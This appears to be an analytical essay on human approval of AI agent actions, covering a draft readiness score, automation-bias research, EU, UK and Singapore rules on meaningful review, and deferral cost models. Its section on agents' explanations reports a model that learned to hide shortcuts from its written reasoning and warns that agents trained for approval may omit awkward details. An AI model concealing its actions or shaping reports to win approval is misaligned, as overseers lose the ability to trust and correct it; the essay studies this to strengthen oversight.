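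Requiring a written reason for every decision would take a lot of the approver's time. In Sato's purchasing example, the approver needs about 35 minutes to read all 47 requests at the original pace. Spending another 30 seconds on a reason for each would bring the total to about 59 minutes, and most of those reasons would concern harmless purchases. It makes more sense to ask for one sentence on any irreversible action, whether the person approves or refuses it, and nothing on routine ones.

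Sato's rule lets the controller check only whether a reason is present, not whether it is good, and there are arguments for this limit. Software that graded reasons would probably favour long, fluent ones, and an engineer in an emergency shouldn't have to rewrite a sentence until a classifier accepts it. A language model can also produce a specific, plausible reason in seconds, so a stricter check might just lead people to have a model write their reasons. But the limit makes the presence of a reason weak evidence that anyone thought about the decision, and another of Sato's mechanisms treats it as stronger evidence than that.

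### The Human Readiness Score

Before accepting an approval, Sato's controller calculates a Human Readiness Score, which is meant to estimate whether the person is still fit to decide. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is a weighted average of five components:

score = 0.25 × speed + 0.20 × variety + 0.20 × reasons + 0.20 × session length + 0.15 × emotional signs

Each component also runs from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. The speed score falls as the person decides faster than their own baseline, and reaches 0 below three seconds per decision. The variety score falls with each identical decision in a row and reaches 0 at ten. The reasons score is the share of recommended decision records that the person supplied. The session length score stays at 1 for the first quarter of the longest permitted session, then declines to 0 at the limit. The emotional signs score starts at 1 and loses a third for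 each of three signals: erratic response times, negative language in written reasons, and the person's own report.

If the score is below 0.40 and the person shows at least one other sign of fatigue, the controller blocks their approvals and starts the compulsory rest. These signs include making three approvals in a row in under ten seconds each and giving fewer than a tenth of the recommended reasons.

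Sato doesn't test the formula on a deliberate rubber-stamper, but the calculation is simple. The table gives the points earned by a reviewer who, early in a session, approves everything in under three seconds, attaches the same condition each time and shows no emotional signs. One score is for writing no reasons, and the other is for pasting the same boilerplate sentence into every record.

| Component | Maximum | No reasons | Pasted reasons |
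|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Variety | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Session length | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Emotional signs | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Without reasons, the reviewer scores 0.35 and the controller can stop them. Pasting in reasons raises their score to 0.55, and they carry on even though they are no more attentive. They also avoid a warning in the audit log, because the controller issues one only when the score is below 0.55. With an eight-hour session limit, their score doesn't drop below 0.40 until six and a half hours in.

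The example uses approvals with conditions because Sato recommends giving reasons for those but not for plain approvals. A reviewer who gives only plain approvals has supplied zero out of zero recommended reasons, and Sato doesn't explain how to score that. If the controller awards full marks, the reviewer scores 0.55 without writing any reasons. If it awards none, it penalises the reviewer for omitting reasons that Sato doesn't recommend.

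The score can also stop a careful person. An engineer near the end of a long session might correctly attach the same condition to ten deletions in a row, take longer over the difficult ones and write no reasons. They would get 0.25 for speed, 0.10 for emotional signs because their response times vary, and nothing for variety, reasons or session length. The total is again 0.35, and the missing reasons count as the further sign of fatigue. The engineer may well need a rest, but the score doesn't distinguish them from someone who never looked at the deletions.

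The tone of a written reason can also affect the score, so an engineer who writes "I'm worried this is our last backup" could lose 0.05 for negative language. Sato therefore lets software respond to a reason's tone but forbids it to consider whether the reason makes sense. Sato anticipates some ways of gaming the score, such as restarting sessions or timing requests to match the reviewer's fast periods, but not pasted reasons.

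The score is still useful, since a sudden fall in decision time is worth an alert. But the reasons component should probably be removed, or at least changed to ignore reasons that repeat earlier ones word for word. Software can detect repetition without judging quality.

### Does having to justify a decision improve it?

A written reason might still be worthwhile if people think harder when they know they must write one. Psychologists study this effect as accountability. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based hiring, defines accountability as a person's obligation to explain and justify a decision, as distinct from responsibility, the duty to complete a task, which people can take on themselves. It also notes that people who share a task with an automatic system may feel less responsible for the result.

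Wilkins, in a university thesis, cites an experiment on automation bias by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as showing that accountability improves performance. Wilkins also notes that much of the research concerns people dealing with other people, and surprisingly little concerns people working with machines.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots in simulated flights. The pilots could err by missing a problem that the automation hadn't flagged, or by following an automated cue without checking it. An engineer who accepts "unused volume" without opening the backup schedule makes the second error. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. In a later analysis, the researchers found that pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did better. Conscientious pilots may both feel more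 accountable and check more, so this finding doesn't mean that a form can create the feeling.

Reviews of the wider literature are also mixed. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, ask when accountability weakens biases, leaves them alone or strengthens them, as does Lerner (2003). Hall (2015) lists studies that link accountability to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. Requiring people to justify themselves is therefore too crude a rule, and it matters a good deal who asks for the justification and what they ask for.

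People may slant the reasons they record to suit whoever will read them. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting about advertising copy with real account, research and creative staff from several agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information. An engineer whose manager wants the server fixed by five o'clock has a similar incentive to record why the deletion is fine. The pressure would be weaker if someone with no stake in the deadline read the reasons.

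People can be asked to justify how things turned out (outcome accountability) or how they decided (process accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that emphasise the benefits of process accountability, and notes blind spots in that research. Process is the better thing to examine when disasters are rare, because an engineer who approves deletions without reading them will have a perfect record until one removes something important. The danger is that the process becomes a checklist people complete without thinking.

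In hospitals, prescribing software often asks doctors for a reason when they override a warning about an allergy or a drug interaction, and a short menu lets them answer quickly. An entry such as "will monitor" records what the doctor intends to do, but not why the drug is worth the risk or what the doctor will watch for. The same entry can come from a doctor who knows that the patient has taken the drug safely for years or from one who just wants to dismiss the warning. Agent designers who offer a menu of reasons should expect similarly uninformative entries, such as "reviewed and approved".

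On this evidence, requiring a reason helps modestly at best. It seems most likely to help when engineers know, before reading the request, that a well-informed colleague may ask how they checked it. If a text box appears after they have clicked "approve", they will mostly use it to defend a decision they have already made.

### Can a reviewer rely on the agent's explanation?

Even a conscientious engineer often starts from the agent's account, which can be incomplete in ways that are hard to spot. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the written reasoning could have taken the 61% drop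 as a sign of better behaviour, although it didn't show that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. Google uses the case to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This was an accident in training, and a company that only uses an agent doesn't apply such penalties. But a milder version could happen if a developer trains an agent to produce requests that people approve. Awkward details make approval less likely, so the agent may learn to leave them out. It is safer to use agents' stated reasons as evidence for investigators than to base rewards or punishments on them.

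An honest explanation may not help much either. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) reports an experiment in which an automated aid recommended manoeuvres and was sometimes wrong. On the eight trials with bad advice, people with a more transparent version of the aid followed it 60.6% of the time, against 51.3% for those without. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so it is weak evidence that transparency does harm, but it gives no support to the idea that transparency protects people. Participants did notice some of the errors, since they followed correct advice 75.3% of the time and wrong advice 56.6% of the time.

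A suggestion given without reasons can sway even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

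The suggestions were simulated and the error rate was high, so those figures don't transfer directly to a hospital or a server room. Still, the sequence is worryingly similar to what an engineer experiences after seeing an agent be right all week. The review also suggests that fluent, confident language may make people more likely to accept machine advice, though none of the studies it found tested this directly.

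These results count against letting the controller mark one option as recommended, which Sato's request allows despite the rules on neutral wording and order. The mark could easily influence the engineer more than the wording does. For an irreversible action, it would be safer to omit the mark or show it only after the engineer has chosen.

It would also help to separate what the agent believes from what software has measured. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on how banks could document their agents, labels each item of information as measured, checked against the running configuration, taken from a signed document, attested by a named owner, or absent. The labels were designed for a standing profile of an agent, but they would also suit an approval request. "Unused" would then appear as the agent's claim, next to a measured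 fact such as "last written at 02:00 today by the nightly backup job". The engineer would have a reason to check the claim without having to distrust the agent in general.

### Records that show whether the review was real

If written reasons are easy to fake and explanations are unreliable, a company needs other evidence that its reviewers are checking the agent's proposals. Hsu and colleagues would look for it in the approval logs. Under their scheme, a bank can't claim that a person approves every material action just because the software has an approval button. The logs have to show reviewers taking time and sometimes editing or rejecting proposals. If reviewers consistently approve by reflex, Hsu and colleagues reclassify the agent as one that handles the whole task itself and asks for help only at certain moments. Any assurance that depended on a person approving every material action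 then fails.

Each of these measures can mislead on its own. Decision times are most useful as a distribution. Four seconds may be enough to approve deleting an empty test volume, but something is wrong if the same engineer also approves deleting two terabytes of backups in four seconds. Comparing reviewers only with their own baseline, as Sato's speed component does, would miss one who took four seconds from the first request onwards. Rejection and edit rates, like the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, depend partly on how many requests are harmless, so they are more informative when the company compares reviewers who handle similar requests.

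A log should also establish exactly what the person approved. In Sato's design, this requires signatures from both the engineer and the controller. Hsu and colleagues add that the screen must show the specific resource the action will affect and the consequences. A signed approval of "delete unused volume" is good evidence that somebody clicked, but it doesn't reliably show that they agreed to destroy the backups. It would be sensible to keep a copy of the screen as the engineer saw it, because the database may include a volume name that the interface never displayed.

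Keeping this evidence is a problem because it is also surveillance of employees. Sato requires the controller to log the readiness score with every approval, but to delete the data behind the score by the end of the day unless the person consents. It isn't clear what an auditor would still find a month later. Decisions and decision times are less sensitive than a guess about somebody's emotional state, and probably more useful.

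Planted test cases give the most direct evidence of whether reviewers catch errors. Hsu and colleagues suggest periodically inserting proposals that contain a material error, and blocking the action if the reviewer approves it. For example, a company could ask its engineers to approve deleting a volume that the request describes as unused but the backup schedule lists as a destination. Because the company knows the right answer, it can measure the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Ordinary logs can't supply this rate because nobody knows how many harmful requests they contain.

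A few tests give only a rough estimate of one person's catch rate. If an engineer catches eight of ten planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%. With 80 out of 100 it narrows to about 71% to 87%, but few engineers could see 100 planted requests in a quarter without starting to expect them. Pooling results across a team is more practical and less of a trap for individuals. The planted errors need to resemble the ones agents really make, because an engineer who reliably notices a misspelt server name may still approve a request to delete a backup volume that should be kept.

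## What law and official guidance count as human review

A company can plant errors in its approval queue to measure how often reviewers notice them, but this doesn't settle whether the law would count their approvals as human review. That legal question hardly arises for the engineer and the backup volume. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems, in areas such as hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. EU data protection law restricts automated decisions only when they seriously affect a person. An agent that frees disk space on an ordinary company's server falls outside both rules, although if the backups contained personal data, the company may still have breached its duty to keep that data secure.

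A bank's loan desk is a better test. Suppose an agent reads applications, scores each one and proposes to grant or refuse the loan. A loan officer has to approve a refusal before the letter goes out. The refusal could pass this gate in four ways:

- the officer opens the file, checks the applicant's income and agrees with the agent;
- the officer clicks "approve" after two seconds;
- nobody answers for 15 minutes, so the software sends the letter;
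- a second AI model checks the refusal and approves it.

### The EU AI Act

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider (the company that puts a high-risk system on the market) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the loan agent must be able to:

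- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The officer must be able to do all of these things, but nothing in the list requires the officer to do any of them for a particular applicant. The item on automation bias is especially weak, because someone can be aware of the tendency and still give in to it. The word "effectively" is the best basis for a stricter reading, because it would be hard to argue that people effectively oversee a system if they approve each of its proposals within two seconds.

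Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify each match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the law considers it disproportionate.

The bank also has duties as the deployer (the organisation using the system). Under Article 26, also in the Commission's text, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. But the bank remains free to organise its own staff, and the article sets no limit on how many files one officer may handle. A regulator could argue that "support" includes enough time to read the files.

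The Act's logging duties cover the system more fully than the person reviewing its output. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers (under Article 19) and deployers generally have to keep these logs for at least six months. The logs have to identify the people who verified a result only when the system is used for remote biometric identification. The paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and how people exercised their oversight. That seems right for the loan desk, where a log could show the score, the refusal and the time of the letter without showing whether the officer opened the file. The bank would have to record that separately, along with the officer's reasons.

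None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late. Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that buys its loan agent in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

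### GDPR and the token gesture

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies, and it is stricter about whether a person took part. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

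Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the bank relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A fully automatic refusal can therefore be lawful, but the bank has to justify it.

The bank cannot avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve" on automated decisions. Joint guidelines from the European data protection authorities, quoted by Spain's authority, the AEPD, in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, require oversight to be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without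 any actual influence on the result, the guidelines still treat the decision as solely automated.

This is close to a legal definition of rubber-stamping. The word "routinely" suggests that a regulator would look for a pattern, so one hurried approval probably wouldn't turn a reviewed decision into an automated one, but a month of hurried approvals might.

The Dutch authority published more detailed guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, reviewers must consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. The loan officer might know that the applicant started a better-paid job after the agent collected its data. An officer who sees only the score and the agent's summary can't consider such factors, however long they spend on the review.

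Courts have given companies little guidance, a point made in a comment quoted in AP's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch authority's earlier draft. In one of the few relevant rulings, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in April 2023 that human involvement in Uber's deactivation of some drivers' accounts had been little more than symbolic.

### When a score is already the decision

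The EU's highest court decided *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case, in 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about her. When she asked what data it held on her, SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

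If SCHUFA was right about who decided, it would not have to explain its logic to OQ, because it had made no automated decision, and the lender couldn't explain it, because lenders generally don't have the details. The court closed this gap by ruling that a score can itself be an automated decision if another party "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score almost always led a bank to refuse a loan.

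The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle and applies whether or not the person affected invokes it. It left it to the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised this kind of scoring.

The judgment often matters to companies that put a person at the end of an automated process, but it doesn't set a standard for that person's work. The court never examined how carefully a loan officer read OQ's file. Its decision depended on how strongly the lender relied on the score, and a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this was a finding of fact by the German court. The judgment also sets no percentage for "almost all".

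It is also unclear whether the ruling covers an agent and an officer in the same bank. The court stressed the risk of a gap in protection when three parties are involved. That gap doesn't arise when one bank runs the agent and employs the officer, because the bank has both the information and the duty to explain. But the court read "decision" broadly, and a recommendation that staff almost always follow affects the applicant just as much when it comes from inside the bank, so a bank would be unwise to assume that employing the officer puts it outside the ruling.

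### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. The new articles are in force from 5 February 2026 and don't apply retroactively. The lawyer Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

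The new law adopts the idea behind the European guidelines. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explains in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* that a decision counts as solely automated when no person was meaningfully involved in it. The parallel rule for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), adds that anyone judging whether a person was meaningfully involved must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. An officer who adds nothing to the agent's profile of an applicant would be unlikely to meet that test. Ministers can also specify by regulation that certain kinds of involvement do or don't count as meaningful.

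Companies may not realise that their reviewers' involvement doesn't count as human review. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its conclusion that many of those automating recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. The sample is small, but it is easy to assume that a decision isn't solely automated if a recruiter is involved somewhere in the process.

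The consequences of this mistake are now milder in the UK. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, the ICO sees the new rules as a right of challenge with safeguards. A British bank that admits its refusals are automatic can usually keep issuing them, so long as it tells applicants and lets them take a challenge to a person. It therefore has less reason to pretend that somebody reviewed each one. But more people will get decisions that nobody looked at, and only those who challenge them will reach a person.

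### Singapore's checkpoints

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published voluntary guidance specifically for AI agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It recommends that organisations define checkpoints where an agent needs a person's approval, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. It also warns about automation bias and recommends regular checks on whether human oversight still works.

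The backup volume would be an obvious checkpoint under this framework, but no European rule on human review protects it, and a company can ignore the framework without penalty. Bengio and colleagues, who list human oversight among ten principles for managing agents, write that agent governance mechanisms are "only just beginning to emerge".

### The four approvals compared

The table applies each text to the bank's refusal letter. UK law and the GDPR share a column because they have similar standards for what counts as human involvement, though they differ on what follows if there is none.

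| How the refusal passes | AI Act, Article 14 | GDPR and UK law | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful approval | Meets its aim | Human involvement, if the officer can change the result | A real checkpoint |
| Two-second approval | Undecided | Solely automated if the officer routinely has no influence; no minimum time | Defeats the purpose |
| Timeout | Undecided | Solely automated | No human approval |
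| Software reviewer | Doesn't count as the human overseer; otherwise undecided | Solely automated | No human approval |

Under data protection law, the timeout and the software reviewer are easy cases because no person considered the applicant. Adding a second model leaves the process just as automated, however good that model is. The European guidelines call for someone who looks at the relevant data and can change the decision. The bank might argue that a manager took part by choosing the 15-minute limit or testing the second model, but that manager considered a type of case rather than the applicant's data.

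Under the AI Act both are harder to judge. Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons", so a software reviewer can't fill the role. But a person doesn't have to approve each decision, except for biometric matches. The bank could let software approve every refusal while trained staff monitor the results and reverse any mistakes. Whether that is effective oversight probably depends on how quickly the staff notice them and whether a wrongly refused applicant can still get the loan. No court or regulator has decided this yet, and the rules don't apply for another year.

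The two-second approval is the least settled of the four. None of these texts sets a minimum time, and a good rule probably wouldn't, because an officer may have spent ten minutes on the file before opening the approval screen, or may be confirming a refusal that the applicant has already accepted. But the GDPR requires the company to be able to demonstrate that it complies, so a bank with thousands of two-second approvals and no reversals would need other evidence that its officers influence the result, such as how often they catch planted errors.

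### Does Sato's draft specify Article 14?

In the draft's abstract, Sato overstates its role by claiming to provide the technical specification for the human oversight that Article 14 requires. Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do and leaves providers to find suitable measures. The standards meant to help providers are being developed separately and are delayed, and an individual's internet draft has no special status under the Act.

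Several of Sato's references to the Act are also wrong. Sato cites Article 14(3)(d) for mandatory human review in certain fields and Article 14(3)(e) for oversight measures, but paragraph 3 ends at point (b). Sato cites Article 14(3)(b) for understanding the system's limits, which is in 14(4)(a), and places automatic logging under Article 14 instead of Article 12. Sato also describes 14(4)(b) as a requirement to prevent over-reliance, but the text only requires that overseers can remain aware of it. These errors matter because Sato offers the mappings for direct use in compliance documents, and a bank that copied them would be citing provisions that don't exist.

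The mechanism fits Article 14 fairly well in places. It holds an action while a person decides and lets that person redirect or end the session, which gives them a real chance to override the agent. Sato recommends keeping logs for at least 14 months, well over the Act's minimum. The draft also forbids approval by timeout whenever a company's policy sent the action to a person, which is more than Article 14 clearly requires. If the bank's policy sent every refusal to an officer, no refusal could be approved just because the officer didn't respond in time.

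Sato's design fits Article 14's stop button requirement less well. Only the controller can start a hold, and it rejects any decision sent when no hold is open. An officer who notices between requests that the agent is misreading applications therefore can't end the session by sending a decision. Someone would have to suspend the agent's whole mission, which triggers a hold, or use a separate switch. The draft also requires an immediate halt when the budget runs out, which might leave a step half finished, and that isn't obviously the "safe state" Article 14 describes.

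Sato adds that following the draft does not guarantee compliance with any legal requirement, which is more accurate than the abstract. A provider could use the design as one part of its oversight measures, but would still have to show that the people receiving the requests understand the system and can do the job.

### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who researches governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 such policies and found that people are largely unable to provide the oversight expected of them, because they defer to an algorithm's bad advice and often override its good advice. Green also found that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer its critics by pointing to the person in charge. When something goes wrong, that person may also take the blame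 for a system they didn't choose and couldn't correct.

The second problem depends on the first. If loan officers reliably caught the agent's mistakes, the bank could rightly cite their review to reassure people. If they can't, their presence makes a bad system easier to defend and may keep it running longer. Green therefore wants an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency adopted it.

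Johannes Walter, an economic researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, shares this worry and complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that the EU is relying on oversight with no evidence that it works. That is an overstatement, since people in experiments do notice some of a machine's errors, though this is a low standard for a safeguard when someone's loan depends on it.

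Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it doesn't rely on oversight alone. Article 14 aims oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so a provider can't lawfully ship a badly flawed system and leave the officer to fix it. The provider also has to design the system for oversight, and the bank has to staff it with trained people who have authority. These requirements are a fair answer to the charge that the law ignores the problem, but they aren't evidence that a trained officer with a well-designed screen will catch enough errors.

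Testing could show that. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests for Article 14, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works in high-risk uses. A checklist would confirm that the bank's system has an override button and that its officers attended a course. An experiment would give the officers applications that the agent had wrongly refused and count how many refusals they overturned. Only the experiment addresses Green's objection, but it costs far more, so companies will probably prefer the checklist unless regulators insist on the experiment.

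Green's argument is also stronger for predictions than for facts a reviewer can check. Green studied government algorithms, many of which predict what people will do. A loan officer faces the same difficulty, because nobody can look up whether an applicant will repay in three years. The engineer can check the backup schedule to see whether the volume is in use. Human review is therefore more likely to work for the deletion than for the loan. The AI Act's oversight duties don't cover the deletion, but for loans the Act will require some form of human oversight of new systems from December 2027.

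If officers fail the test, Green would require the organisation to abandon the system or prove that it is safe without them. Under the AI Act, the provider could instead redesign the screen and the bank could retrain its staff, then repeat the test. That is reasonable if the system is otherwise sound and the next test is as hard as the last. But in the meantime, the bank may keep refusing loans and telling applicants that a person reviewed each decision.

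## Theory: how many decisions should go to a person

The laws and guidance on human oversight don't settle how many of an agent's decisions a person should see. A short calculation gives a first answer. For any action the agent proposes, let:

- p be the chance that the action is harmful;
- L be the loss if a harmful action goes ahead;
- r be the reviewer's catch rate;
- c be the cost of asking, including the reviewer's time and any delay.

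If the agent acts without asking, the average loss over many such actions is p × L. If it asks first, the company pays c every time and still suffers the harm that the reviewer misses, which averages p × L × (1 − r). Asking is therefore worth it when:

p × L × r > c

An action with a 0.1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss has an expected loss of $10. If a review costs $2, or about a minute of an engineer's time at $120 an hour, the agent should ask a reviewer who catches every harmful action. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of them, as the paid testers did in Anthropic's experiment, saves an average of $1.36, which is less than the review costs. Asking saves money only if the reviewer catches more than 20% of harmful actions.

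The answer reverses because the stakes are modest. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that a storage volume holds the company's only backups, and that losing them would cost $500,000. The average loss from deleting it unchecked is $25,000. Even the reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistakes would reduce that by $3,400 for $2, so the agent should clearly ask. But the remaining average loss of $21,600 is still far too high, so the company also needs a better check.

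The rule leaves out harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses. In the $10,000 example, if the engineer refuses 2% of harmless actions and each refusal wastes $50 of work, asking costs about $1 more and the break-even catch rate rises to 30%. The chance of harm is also hard to estimate. If it is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, even a perfect reviewer saves only $1, and few companies have enough records of rare accidents to distinguish between those two rates.

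### A weak reviewer doesn't make the action safe

The calculation compares asking a person with letting the action run unchecked, but a company usually has other options. The table gives the average cost of each for the $10,000 example.

| What the company does | Average cost per action |
|---|---|
| Lets the action run unchecked | $10.00 |
| Asks a person who catches 13.6% | $10.64 |
| Asks a perfect reviewer | $2.00 |
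| Uses a software reviewer that catches 89% | $1.10 plus the cost of the check |
| Blocks the action | Whatever the action was worth |

The 89% is the rate at which Anthropic's software reviewer blocked the same dangerous commands. The reviewer may do worse on a deletion whose danger depends on a backup schedule it can't see. If no good check is available and the action is worth only $5 to the company, the agent shouldn't take it.

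The company can also change the numbers in the rule. If its storage provider delays deletions by 48 hours, a mistaken deletion might cost $100 instead of $10,000, and nobody needs to review deletions in advance. Or the company can help the reviewer catch more mistakes. With a 50% catch rate, each $2 review saves $5, a net gain of $3. Across 1,000 such requests in a year, it would be worth spending up to $3,000 on training or a clearer approval screen to reach that rate.

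How much an agent loses by asking a person depends partly on what it does while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that can either search for an answer or ask a person. In the settings where an agent could repeat its search, giving it one more unit of useful work to do while it waited raised the optimal number of human answers in at least 88% of cases. Letting the agent withdraw a question left it better off in all of these settings, but in 19% to 40% of them it also increased the number of answers people had to give.

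These are questions about missing information, and an agent can't get permission to delete something by searching for it. But the same incentive applies to approvals. A company that lets its agents wait with little penalty should expect more requests, and if twenty agents share one engineer, that engineer's attention may run out first.

### Chow's reject option

The cost rule is much older than AI agents. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out when a pattern recognition system, such as a machine that reads printed characters, should decline to answer. Declining more often reduces errors but leaves more work for someone else.

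Chow's rule can be written with a penalty of 1 for an error and c for declining to answer. A system that is 70% sure of its best guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, so the average penalty for guessing is 0.3. If the penalty for declining is 0.2, the system should decline. In general, it should answer only when its confidence is above 1 − c, which is 80% here. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same figure and points out that the exact confidence doesn't matter above that threshold. The system answers whether it is 88% or 96% sure.

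This is the cost rule with a perfect reviewer. For a $10,000 loss and a $2 review, c is 0.0002, so an agent should act alone only if it is more than 99.98% sure that the action is harmless. An agent that is 97% sure it should delete a volume falls far short of that threshold. A claim of 99.98% would also be hard to check, because the agent would have to complete about 15,000 similar actions without an error before the company could be 95% confident that its error rate was low enough.

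An agent can be wrong for two reasons, which *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous if the available information doesn't settle the answer. For example, "unattached, two terabytes" could describe either an abandoned volume or a backup. Checking the backup schedule would help here, but more training data wouldn't. A case is novel if it is unlike anything in the training data, and a model may be confidently wrong about it.

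Hendrickx and colleagues also compare ways to build the part that declines. It can use the model's own confidence, but then it is only as reliable as that confidence. It can also be a separate filter that examines the case before the model does, which works with any model but can't learn from the model's particular mistakes. Self-declared and structural triggers have much the same strengths and weaknesses as these two designs, respectively, which is a good reason to use both.

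### Learning when to defer

Chow's rule depends on how sure the model is, but not on how good the person is. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces this objection to Madras and colleagues, who proposed "learning to defer" in 2018. The resulting rule is to hand over a case when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. If the model is 70% sure and the expert would be right 60% of the time, the model should keep the case, although Chow's rule with a cost of 0.2 would hand it over.

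A developer can train a system to decide which cases to hand to an expert by adding "defer" to its list of possible answers. For each past case, training raises the score of the correct answer, and it raises the score of "defer" only if the expert got that case right. The system then hands over any case where "defer" scores highest. For example, it might learn that a loan officer is good at judging self-employed applicants but poor at spotting forged payslips.

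This method is harder to apply to an approval gate. It requires past cases with known right answers, and for most approvals the right answer is never established. The expert in this research also usually decides alone, while an engineer at a gate has already read the agent's proposal. An engineer who would identify a backup volume nine times out of ten may do worse after reading "unused volume", so the company should measure the catch rate with the agent's description on the screen.

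The basic rule also sets no limit on each person's workload. If one fraud analyst is more accurate than the model and every other analyst, the rule sends that analyst every case. DeCCaF, a system by Alves and colleagues, caps each person's workload. One model estimates the right answer, another estimates each analyst's chance of getting the case right, and a solver assigns the whole batch within the caps. The system can also weight a missed fraud more heavily than a false alarm. In tests on synthetic bank account applications with nine simulated analysts, it reduced weighted errors by 8.4% on average.

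A limit on daily reviews can raise the cost of asking. Suppose an engineer has time for 25 reviews a day, and the least valuable of today's 25 saves $30 on average. Adding a request that would save $10 displaces the one that saves $30, so asking costs the company far more than $2. The company should rank requests by p × L × r and send the engineer the top 25. For the rest, it needs another safeguard or a second engineer.

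Alves and colleagues also argue against training a model to specialise in the cases it will decide itself. Such a model is weakest on the cases it is meant to hand over, so it does badly when nobody is available to take them. An agent that falls back on its own judgement when a request times out would have the same problem.

### Reviewers who get tired

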